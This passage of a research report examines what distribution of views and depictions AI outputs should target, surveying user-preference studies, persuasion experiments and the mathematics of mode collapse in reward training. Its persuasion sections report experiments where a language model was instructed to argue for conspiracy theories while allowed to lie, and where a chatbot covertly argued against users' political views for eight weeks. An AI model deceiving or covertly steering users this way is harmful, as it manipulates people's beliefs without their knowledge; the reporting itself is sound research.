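In the last column, the lottery does worse than a coin toss because it usually follows nine weak preferences over one strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, depending on people's preferences, the lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total.

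Majority rule does even worse than the lottery in this example, so the proof is no reason to prefer the most common answer. The result also depends on scoring a coin toss as zero. If people with the same preferences instead score 0 for losing and 2 or 24 points for winning, A is worth 18 points in total and B is worth 24. The lottery then averages 18.6 points, or 78% of the best total.

Real disagreements may also be less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the lottery on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, crash dilemmas and language model responses. In all four, it lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, because the data didn't combine a very strong minority preference with a weak majority one.

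Maximising total welfare doesn't protect everyone either. In the data on language model responses, which covered 2,387 people, maximising the total, standard preference training and the lottery each left some people worse off than random choice would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest maximising the total subject to a limit on how much any one person can lose. The limit protected the people who would have lost most, but stricter limits reduced the average benefit.

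### What this means for each target

Giving the most common answer is fair when people take turns being in the minority, but it shuts out people who are always in the minority. A government can at least defend majority rule by saying that only one policy can be law. A developer can't defend a model's opinions this way, because the model can just as easily give a different view the next time it is asked.

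Matching has the best claim to fairness when lasting groups disagree about values and each response can give only one view. It gives everyone in the reference population equal influence, and over many responses, most of the bad luck that makes lotteries unattractive elsewhere evens out. Matching is a weaker choice for serious, one-off decisions, and it can be harmful when a few people care far more than the rest.

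Giving each view an equal share is hard to defend as fair to the people who hold them, unless the groups are about the same size or everyone should have the same chance of getting their way, however many people agree with them. Equal shares make more sense if the aim is to treat the views themselves equally, as when a student wants to practise arguing each side of a debate.

The proofs assume that people's preferences and weights are given, so they don't establish who should count or how much. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights, which they call a governance question. Feffer and colleagues want people to discuss their differences in addition to having software combine their answers. Residents of the congested road may deserve more influence over the charge than people who never go there, but someone has to decide how much more.

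## What users want, and what the outputs do to their beliefs

Arguments about fairness usually take people's preferences as given, but researchers have asked people which proportions they want in generated pictures. They have also tested whether skewed or balanced pictures change what people believe. Both sides of the dispute over pictures rely on such an effect. Supporters of matching the population expect accurate sets of pictures to leave accurate impressions, while Friedrich and colleagues hope balanced sets will encourage young people to enter jobs dominated by the other sex.

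### Choosing one picture out of eleven

Richter and colleagues recruited 719 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant first estimated 15 statistics, such as how many firefighters in ten are men. Six covered the categories in the study: CEO, firefighter, nurse, kindergartner (apparently meaning the teacher), thief and terrorist. The other nine were included to hide the study's purpose. Each participant then looked at 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from one category, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and said which mix was appropriate.

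Overall, 26% chose exactly the mix they had estimated. Another 14% thought the category was mixed but wanted ten people of the typical gender, which is what a model that always gives the most common answer would produce. A further 12% wanted the real majority to be the smaller group, and only 5% wanted five men and five women.

| Category | Same as own estimate | Between estimate and parity | More lopsided than estimate | Parity | Majority reversed |
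|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 18 | 43 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Firefighter | 32 | 14 | 37 | 4 | 10 |
| Nurse | 26 | 29 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Kindergartner | 30 | 21 | 33 | 3 | 8 |
| Terrorist | 24 | 23 | 32 | 3 | 13 |
| Thief | 26 | 14 | 31 | 4 | 12 |
| Average | 26 | 24 | 27 | 5 | 12 |

(Percentages of participants. The rest thought the category was evenly split or got the majority wrong.)

Richter and colleagues call 26% a lower bound on support for matching, because matching was harder to choose than parity. Participants who wanted parity only had to find the picture with five women, while those who wanted a match had to remember one of their 15 estimates. About half of the participants chose a picture with the right majority but not the number they had estimated, and two-thirds of these were off by one person in ten. If everyone who was off by one was trying to match, support for matching would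 be about 60%.

That figure is too generous, because forgetful people should err in each direction about equally often. For CEOs, 43% chose a picture closer to parity than their estimate, and only 12% chose a more lopsided one. On average, participants thought 80% of CEOs were men and wanted about 66%. They also wanted more male nurses than they thought there were. Many people therefore seem to want somewhat more balance than exists, but much less than equal shares would give. Participants also moved towards parity for terrorists, so this isn't only a wish to show women in good jobs.

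For firefighters, the misses mostly went the other way. The average choice was still close to the average estimate, partly because the 10% who reversed the majority shifted it back. So an average can seem to support matching even when a large group would rather see typical firefighters.

Some of the 12% who reversed the majority probably answered carelessly, though their choice looks like support for substantive equality. The share was about as high for thieves and terrorists, where drawing mostly women wouldn't help a disadvantaged group. Five of the 11 pictures reversed the majority and only one showed parity, so someone clicking at random would choose a reversal five times as often as parity.

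The results were similar for men and women, and for people with high and low scores on a questionnaire about sexism. Participants' own estimates predicted their choices, and those estimates were often wrong. Participants put women at 18% of firefighters, while the official figure is 8%. A model that matched the official figure would draw fewer than half as many women as participants thought realistic. Richter and colleagues didn't show participants the real figures, so it is unclear whether people who say they want realism would accept the statistics.

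### Why a second survey found more support for equal shares

In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) asked 525 Americans to choose a policy for how image models should depict people at work.

| Policy | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Accurate numbers of women and men, even where society has disparities | 44% |
| Equal numbers, whatever the real distribution | 32.4% |
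| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| More women than men, if it helps reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerated numbers that amplify real disparities | 1.3% |

Accuracy was again the most common choice, though it didn't win a majority of all respondents. Among those with a preference, 54% chose accuracy and 40% chose equal numbers. Only 5% chose equal numbers in the experiment by Richter and colleagues, but the format of the questions could explain most of the gap between 40% and 5%.

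Sim and colleagues gave participants no option between "accurate" and "equal", so someone who thought eight in ten CEOs were men and wanted to see seven had to pick one of the two. In the other experiment, 24% of participants chose a mix between their estimate and parity. If all of them had picked "equal" when forced to choose, support for equal shares would have risen from 5% to 29%, close to the 32.4% in Sim and colleagues' study. Some of that 24% were probably trying to match the population, so this can't fully explain the difference.

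People may also judge a principle differently from a picture. "Equal numbers" sounds fair as a policy for all professions, but a picture of five male and five female firefighters may look wrong to someone who has just estimated that eight in ten are men. The effect is even clearer for exaggeration: only 1.3% of people supported it when told it would amplify disparities, but 27% of participants in the picture experiment chose a mix more lopsided than their own estimate.

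The fourth policy is also a poor test of whether people want counter-stereotypical pictures, although Sim and colleagues call it counter-stereotypical. It would show more women than men in every profession, including nursing, where women are already the majority. A person who wanted more pictures of male nurses and female engineers had no suitable option.

Two-thirds of the 525 participants had just seen pictures with equal numbers of men and women or with the usual genders reversed, which may have changed some women's answers. Most women who had seen only pictures of objects chose accuracy, while equal numbers was the most popular choice among women in the other two groups. Men mostly chose accuracy whatever they had seen.

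Developers can therefore cite both surveys in support of matching the population, and one of them in support of equal shares. Neither survey shows a preference strong enough to justify ignoring people who want a different default. Both covered only gender and only the United States, so they are weak evidence about race or about users elsewhere.

### Tests of unconscious stereotypes

Sim and colleagues ran three studies with 1,881 people in total and asked the policy question at the end of the last one. Participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They selected 12 occupations from a menu and saw four pictures of each. Six, such as physicist, have a male stereotype, and six, such as nurse, have a female one. The researchers controlled how many of the four pictures showed women.

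Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words using two keys. A positive score means the person sorted faster when words like "genius" shared a key with words for men than when they shared one with words for women. A score of zero means the person sorted equally fast either way.

| Pictures for each occupation | Study 1 (833 people) | Study 2 (523) | Study 3 (525) |
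|---|---|---|---|
| None, only pictures of objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None, no pictures at all | | 0.18 | |
| Four of the stereotypical gender | 0.18 | | |
| At least three of the stereotypical gender | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| Four of the other gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures didn't raise the score, and balanced pictures didn't lower it. In Study 1, pictures that reversed the usual genders lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations compared with pictures of objects. In Study 2, the drop was statistically significant only when compared with people who had seen no pictures, at 0.21 standard deviations. In Study 3, the effect disappeared. A simple average of the three comparisons with pictures of objects gives a drop of about 0.11 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

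Sim and colleagues suggest that Study 3 may have failed because it took place in February 2025, just after a presidential inauguration, when news about diversity programmes had worn people out. They didn't test this explanation, and an effect that was weak from the start would produce the same pattern.

These results count against the claim that balanced pictures quickly weaken unconscious stereotypes, and against the claim that a few stereotypical pictures strengthen them. But participants associated men with brilliance before they saw any pictures, and a session of about 15 minutes may be too short to strengthen an association absorbed over many years. In the first two studies, people who used image generators more often agreed more with sexist statements. That might be an effect of long exposure, or people with those views may use image generators more.

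The test also measured something quite different from the effect Friedrich and colleagues hope for. A picture of a female engineer could make a girl more interested in engineering without changing how quickly she sorts the word "genius".

### Tests of what viewers believe about a job

Pictures had clearer effects when researchers asked about the occupations shown. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four survey experiments with Americans. In one, participants saw six portraits of people in one job (accountant, mathematician or tailor), either all men or three men and three women. They then estimated the percentage of people in that job in the United States who are men. A separate group answered without seeing any pictures. It had 135 people, a number chosen to detect a medium-sized effect of half a standard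 deviation.

Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw six men gave higher estimates and those who saw a balanced set gave lower ones. Results were similar for estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. Diverse portraits lowered estimates of the share of chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White, but all-White portraits had no significant effect.

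Half of the participants who saw pictures were told that an AI had made them, and the other half were told that an artist had. The attribution made no significant difference. Labeling pictures as AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to stop viewers from treating them as evidence about the world.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe a lower estimate as a reduction in bias, but it can also be less accurate. Suppose 92% of people in a job are men and viewers initially guess 82%. A balanced set that lowers their guess to 75% moves them further from the truth. A supporter of equal shares might accept this error in order to show that women can do the job, while a supporter of matching would call it misinformation.

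Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, tested search results instead of generated pictures. In a nationally representative sample, 423 Americans each used Google to find descriptions of 22 occupations. One group searched for images, another searched news articles for text, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

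The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group, a small difference on a scale with a range of 2. The difference was larger for some jobs, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. The image group also scored 0.11 higher than the control group on an implicit association test linking men with science, and was still higher three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues treat the implicit result only as suggestive, because such scores varied more between their studies.

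This experiment shows that the usual mix of pictures online can strengthen people's associations. It can't establish which mix would be better, because it compared images with text rather than stereotypical images with balanced ones.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) repeatedly showed 100 participants six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants then saw portraits of financial managers generated by the image model Stable Diffusion, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and answered the same kind of question again. White men made up 85% of the portraits, although men of all races hold only 44% of these jobs in the United States.

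Participants picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the portraits and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 13 points. Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with slight changes and got the same result, but they don't know how long the effect lasts.

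Such changes could affect decisions about real people. Sim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who saw stereotypical search results favoured men more in hiring than people who saw less stereotypical ones did. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments on magazine covers and film posters with 1,800 Americans. In one, participants saw fashion covers with either all-White or racially diverse models, then rated how strongly they associated words such as "beautiful" and "classy" with each racial group. Across the experiments, diverse content helped reduce biased perceptions of minorities.

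These experiments suggest that pictures can quickly change what people say about who does a job, but that deeper associations are harder to change. Some of the change may come from the set-up, because a person who sees pictures of six male accountants and is then asked how many accountants are men may take the pictures as a hint.

### The missing test of matching

These experiments compared stereotypical pictures with balanced ones, reversed ones or no pictures. None used a set that matched the real proportions, so they don't test whether accurate pictures give people accurate beliefs.

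To test a similar idea, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 participants to estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, then showed them an algorithm's answer. When the algorithm was always correct, the average error in participants' own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. When the algorithm's answers were about 25 points too high, participants' own estimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. Participants gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they weren't copying it.

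This supports the claim that accurate outputs can improve people's judgement. But each answer from the accurate algorithm was correct by itself, whereas viewers of generated pictures must estimate a proportion from the few they see. If a model matches the official figure for firefighters, about 61% of viewers who see six of them will see six men, and sets like that raised people's estimates in the experiment by AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki. A matching model can give accurate impressions only to people who see many of its pictures, or who see sets with a fixed number of women.

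### What people want from political answers

For opinions, some evidence about what people want comes from political campaigns. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how 1,800 people in the United States and Britain judge campaign messages. They report a penalty for trying to persuade people and another for using AI. Users might also dislike an assistant that pushes one side, but their reactions could differ because people already know that campaigns take sides.

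Asking people to rate answers can't simply replace asking them directly about balance. Participants in OvertonBench, for example, could give a high rating to a response that represented their own view and left out everyone else's.

Users can even rate a misleading answer more highly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and afterwards trusted AI more, than those who heard the case against it.

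A company that trained its model on such ratings would reward the false answer. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This supports filtering out false answers, whichever target a company chooses.

### What slanted answers do to opinions

A model that openly argues for one side can be very persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models changed views more than standard campaign advertisements did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations and found that the AI systems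 were reliably more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how much information an AI can supply quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. If people are persuaded mostly by information, a model that answers only "yes" to the road charge should change fewer minds than one that adds a page of arguments. A company whose model gives only the most common answer could reduce the model's influence by keeping that answer short.

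These experiments put people into political conversations they might never have started. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other participants used a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

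| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, since the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing.

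The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. Only 60% of the people with the covert chatbot ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But even if the whole effect came from those 60%, it would average only about 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034 divided by 0.6), less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark therefore seems to persuade much less than a full argument.

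A model's default answer still matters. A user who asks whether the city should charge drivers has already raised the subject, so the model can address it directly. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this case. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable view or a balanced account of the pros and cons. People who got the favourable view ended up 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media than those who got the balanced account. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101.

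That result supports showing the range of views on contested questions, at least for people who don't want a model to influence them. It counts most against giving everyone the most common answer, because that pushes all users in the same direction. Matching the population pushes some users towards yes and others towards no, so the effects partly cancel out across the public. But each user still gets a one-sided answer, and only a response with several views avoids that.

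Agreeing with users may be less harmful than it sounds. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told a model to either strengthen or weaken people's existing views on subjects like housing and immigration. Conversations made people less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that a model could make them more confident. If this holds more widely, users who always ask for answers from their own side may not become more convinced.

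The effects outside experiments remain uncertain. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies haven't led to persuasion in the real world. The field experiment is consistent with that argument as far as covert persuasion goes, but it didn't test what happens when millions of people ask the same question and get the same answer.

### When the model helps to form the preference

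If outputs change beliefs, a developer can't treat users' preferences as a standard independent of those outputs. Participants in the experiment by Richter and colleagues mostly wanted pictures close to their own estimates. Pictures can change those estimates, and so could also change which pictures people find appropriate.

A simple formula shows where this could lead. Suppose that in each round people give some weight *c* to what the model shows them and keep the rest of their old belief:

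```
new belief  =  (1 − c) × old belief  +  c × share shown by the model
```

Suppose people believe that women are 18% of firefighters, and each round they move their estimate 10% of the way toward the share in a model's pictures. After ten rounds, a model that matches the official 8% would lower their estimate to about 11%, one that gives equal shares would raise it to 39%, and one that draws only men would lower it to 6%. If people still wanted pictures that matched their beliefs, the users of each model would find it more realistic than they had at the start. High satisfaction after years of use would then be poor evidence that the developer had chosen the right target.

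The 10% weight is only an illustration, and real people also learn from news, colleagues and the firefighters they meet. But the effect has the same direction as long as people give the pictures some weight.

The same formula gives a different result for opinions. Here *c* is the share of people who adopt the model's answer in each round, and the table shows the road-charge survey after ten rounds with *c* at 10%.

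| Target | Yes | No | Rush hour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion at the start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Matching | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Equal shares | 43% | 32% | 25% |
| Most common answer | 86% | 10% | 3% |

(Rounded.)

Matching the population leaves public opinion unchanged on average, because people adopt each answer in proportion to its existing support. This is a substantial advantage for a company that wants to avoid steering the public. Giving equal shares pushes opinion towards an even split, while giving the most common answer pushes it towards unanimity. But the calculation assumes that all three answers are equally convincing, and preserving opinion doesn't help when most people are wrong.

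A model can also influence people whose answers are later used as training data. Glickman and Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, when exactly half the groups were sadder. People answered "sad" 53% of the time, and a model trained on their answers did so 65% of the time, amplifying their bias. New participants answered "sad" 50% of the time before working with that model and 56% while working with it, reaching 61% in the last round. If a developer had then collected the new participants' answers as data on what people think, the data would have contained the model's bias.

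Users are unlikely to notice this. In the experiment with moving dots, the biased and accurate algorithms influenced people by the same amount, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking users whether a model has changed their views is therefore not a reliable check.

Developers could break this loop by asking people which rule they want rather than which number looks right. Someone can want accurate pictures while being wrong about how many firefighters are women. If users want accuracy, the developer could use labour statistics, which generated pictures don't directly affect. This would work for pictures of occupations, at least until the pictures change who applies for the jobs. It would work less well for opinions, because the model may already have influenced the people who answer opinion polls.

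The preferred rule might change too, but the evidence for this, from women's answers in Sim and colleagues' third study, is weak. The study had only about 250 women, spread over three groups and five answers, and the pictures participants had seen made no significant difference to how acceptable they rated each policy.

Developers could reduce the problem by surveying people before they have used a model much. They could show people the real figures and several possible sets of pictures, then ask again after people have heard the arguments for each rule. Richter and colleagues suggest something similar, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. A preference that people still held after this process would deserve more weight than a quick choice among 11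 pictures.

It still wouldn't settle what the default should be, because the pictures can also affect people who never use the model, such as a woman interviewed for a job at a fire service by people who have seen them. Richter and colleagues accept that designers may put an ethical ideal ahead of what users want, and ask those who do to state their value judgements openly.

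## Whether a model can be made to produce a chosen distribution

A developer who has chosen a target distribution still has to get a model to produce it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 78% of the time. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A all 200 times.

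Pretraining pushes a model towards the proportions in its training text, because matching them gives the best log score. Post-training mostly moves the model away from those proportions. This effect is easiest to derive for reward training, in which people or software score the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to raise its scores.

### What reward training does to the shares

Chasing high scores without limit can damage abilities the model already had, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p_i for the share of answer i before training, q_i for its share afterwards and r_i for its reward. Training then looks for the shares q that maximise

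```
J(q)  =  sum of q_i r_i  −  b × (sum of q_i log(q_i / p_i))
```

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the shares haven't changed and grows as they change more. The number b sets the weight of this penalty.

To find the best q, define a new set of shares s:

```
s_i  =  p_i exp(r_i / b) / Z,     where  Z  =  sum of p_i exp(r_i / b)
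```

Taking logarithms gives r_i = b log(s_i / p_i) + b log Z. Putting this into J and cancelling the p_i leaves

```
J(q)  =  b log Z  −  b × (sum of q_i log(q_i / s_i))
```

Only the last sum depends on q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals s, by the same inequality we used for the log score (log t ≤ t − 1). The best new share of each answer is therefore proportional to its old share times exp(reward/b). This is a standard result, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves it in much the same way.

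Suppose a model starts at 70/30 between two answers.

| Penalty b | Common answer earns 1 more | Rare answer earns 1 more | Equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 / 28 | 68 / 32 | 70 / 30 |
| 1 | 86 / 14 | 46 / 54 | 70 / 30 |
| 0.5 | 95 / 5 | 24 / 76 | 70 / 30 |
| 0.1 | 99.998 / 0.002 | 0.01 / 99.99 | 70 / 30 |

The shares barely change when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, the model gives the better-rewarded answer nearly every time, even if that answer was rare at first. The effect depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to b, so a gap of 0.1 with b at 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 1 with b at 0.1.

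Rewards often come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of such comparisons, sets the reward gap equal to the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first answer. If 60% of raters prefer "yes" to "no", the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A generative model that starts at 50/50 then ends at 60/40 if the training setting b is 1, which matches the raters' split. With the same rewards but b set to 0.1, it ends at 98/2.

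### Raters who prefer familiar text

Equal rewards leave the old proportions unchanged, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that answers to questions of taste still lose variety because the ratings are biased. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a conventional joke may get a slightly higher reward than an unusual one that is just as good.

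As a measure of familiarity, they use the probability that a base model (one that has only been pretrained) gives to the text:

```
reward of answer i  =  true quality  +  k log p_i
```

The number k is the strength of the bias. If several answers have the same true quality, the formula for the optimum becomes

```
new share of answer i  is proportional to  p_i × exp(k log p_i / b)  =  p_i^(1 + k/b)
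```

This is the power scale from the start of the report, with *a* equal to 1 + k/b. Any positive bias puts *a* above 1, and a weak penalty makes *a* large.

To test whether k is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had scored as equally correct, and compared the responses' helpfulness ratings with their probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a k of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. With k at 0.57, the road-charge split of 60/30/10 would become 72/24/4 if b is 1 and 99/1/0 if b is 0.1. These splits are only illustrations, because the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The measured k depends on the rating scale and on averaging probabilities over the words of a response.

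### How far the objective is to blame

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that a collapsed model has correctly optimized its training objective. They give two reasons. The first is that the exponential in the formula magnifies differences in reward when the penalty is weak. They mention a b of 0.001, at which a reward gap of 0.01 turns a 70/30 split into 99.998/0.002. The second is that when two answers earn equal rewards, the one that starts out rarer stays rarer, no matter how small b is.

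The second reason is a fault only if the goal is equal shares. If the goal is to match a population, it is good that training preserves a 70/30 split, provided the split was accurate before training.

Their remedy is to raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives. In the 70/30 example with b at 0.1, an extra 0.085 for the rarer answer produces an even split. More generally, a reward of b log(t_i / p_i) turns the starting shares p_i into any target shares t_i. Developers can therefore use reward training to match the population as well as to give equal shares, but they have to know the starting shares and be able to tell which answer each response gives. GX-Chen and colleagues report that their version increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

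*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents collapse, since every answer keeps a share above zero. The shares do stay above zero, but in the last row of the table the losing answer's share is only about 19 in a million.

Dymetman makes a better defence for tasks where software marks each answer right or wrong, so that all right answers earn the same reward. As b shrinks, the ideal result is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among the right ones unchanged. Dymetman attributes collapse to real models being unable to reach this ideal. In Dymetman's example, there are five possible answers, with starting shares of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. Only the first three are right, so the ideal shares for those three are 20%, 44% and 36%. Suppose the model can reach only two distributions, one close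 to the ideal but wrong 7% of the time, and another wrong only 2% of the time but giving a single answer 88% of the time. Once b falls below about 0.06, the second scores higher on the training objective.

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) agree that ideal reward training preserves the proportions among equally good answers. They contrast it with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a correct answer. The answer shown is usually a common one, and the copy favours responses that resemble it, so common answers become more likely even at the theoretical optimum. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded groups of answers, reward training with a penalty kept both groups, while self-distillation kept only one, whatever the strength of the penalty.

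The strongest charge against the objective comes from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They look at the path of training instead of its end point, and find that the gap between two answers changes at the rate

```
change in log(p_i / p_j)  =  p_i a_i  −  p_j a_j
```

where a_i is how far the reward of answer i exceeds the current average. Suppose two right answers, each worth 1, have shares of 56% and 24%, and wrong answers worth 0 have the other 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so each right answer is 0.2 above it. The rate is 0.112 for the common answer and 0.048 for the rare one. The common answer pulls ahead even though the two are equally good, and its lead then makes it grow faster still.

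A penalty opposes this drift, as Sinha and colleagues accept, and the formula for the optimum gives the point where the two balance. But Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping the penalty, which leaves nothing to stop the drift. To correct it, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the model currently gives that answer. Training then settles where shares are proportional to rewards, so rewards of 6, 3 and 1 would produce shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. On a simple grid task, this cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003, though the gain was much smaller on a larger grid (0.00052 to 0.00037).

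The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Collapse is optimal under the penalised objective when rewards differ by much more than b, and people's ratings will nearly always differ a little. If rewards are exactly equal, collapse isn't optimal under that objective, so something in the training process must cause it.

### Describing works where sampling fails

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on several target distributions, running each prompt 200 times at a temperature of 1, and found that the problem is severe in practice. In one prompt, they asked for 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o always answered 1. When they reversed a 70/30 split so that B should get 70%, it answered B every time. The model had evidently processed the instruction, but took it to mean that B was the right answer.

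The model's choices of "random" items were similarly lopsided. It picked 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 10, and it picked heads in 85% of coin flips. It switched to 37 in 52% of calls when told not to pick 42.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. In the 70/30 task, the raw scores of the two answers differed by almost 15, so A was about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Getting to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

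Explaining the procedure to the model didn't help much either. One prompt told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. Its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it followed the rule correctly and answered A every time.

Yet the same model came much closer to the target distribution when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 answers, or for the probabilities themselves. Across five targets, the average total variation distance was 0.03 with either request, compared with 0.52 when they asked for one answer at a time. Six attempts to correct the one-answer prompt, plus the random-number procedure, got the distance no lower than 0.43.

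However, the answers in a list aren't independent of each other. GPT-4o wrote its 20 answers in almost the same order each time, alternating heads and tails for the coin. Asking for a list of one answer worked as badly as ordinary sampling. The model seems to get the proportions right by using the answers it has already written, which it can't do across separate calls.

The gap also appears with real opinions. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from the OpinionQA benchmark and asked GPT-4o to answer each one as 100 different people with specified age, sex, race, education, income and party. The pooled answers were 0.46 from the survey results. When asked once for the whole distribution, GPT-4o gave one that was 0.22 from them. Giving the simulated people the same characteristics as each question's real respondents made no significant difference (0.48). The sampled answers varied too little.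 In a test of 100 combinations of person and question, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 calls.

Describing the distribution was still better than sampling on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, at 0.34 against 0.49 (lower is better). So sampling isn't a safer choice when the model's knowledge is poor.

### Where the narrowing enters

Jang and colleagues also compared three small open models with their post-trained versions. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Meta's Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The developers of OLMo-2 have released a copy of the model from every stage of its training, so researchers can compare the stages.

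| OLMo-2 after | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| Reward training on checkable answers | 0.442 |

A version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code did slightly better than the original, at 0.17, so more training isn't harmful in itself.

The log score can explain the first rise in the table, but the reward formula can't, because that stage uses no rewards. If the training examples contain one answer per question, a model gets the best possible score by giving that answer a probability of 100%. Fine-tuning on examples still matches a population, but that population is a set of model answers with no disagreement in it.

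Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found the pattern this explanation predicts. They had Llama and Qwen models of various sizes write stories, then used a language model to label features such as the setting and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied stories. In separate training runs, variety fell as the models fitted the example answers more closely and as the number of examples grew. Greater capability may therefore make this problem worse unless developers change the training.

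### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five other models.

| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Average distance when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
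| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |

(The last column averages five targets.)

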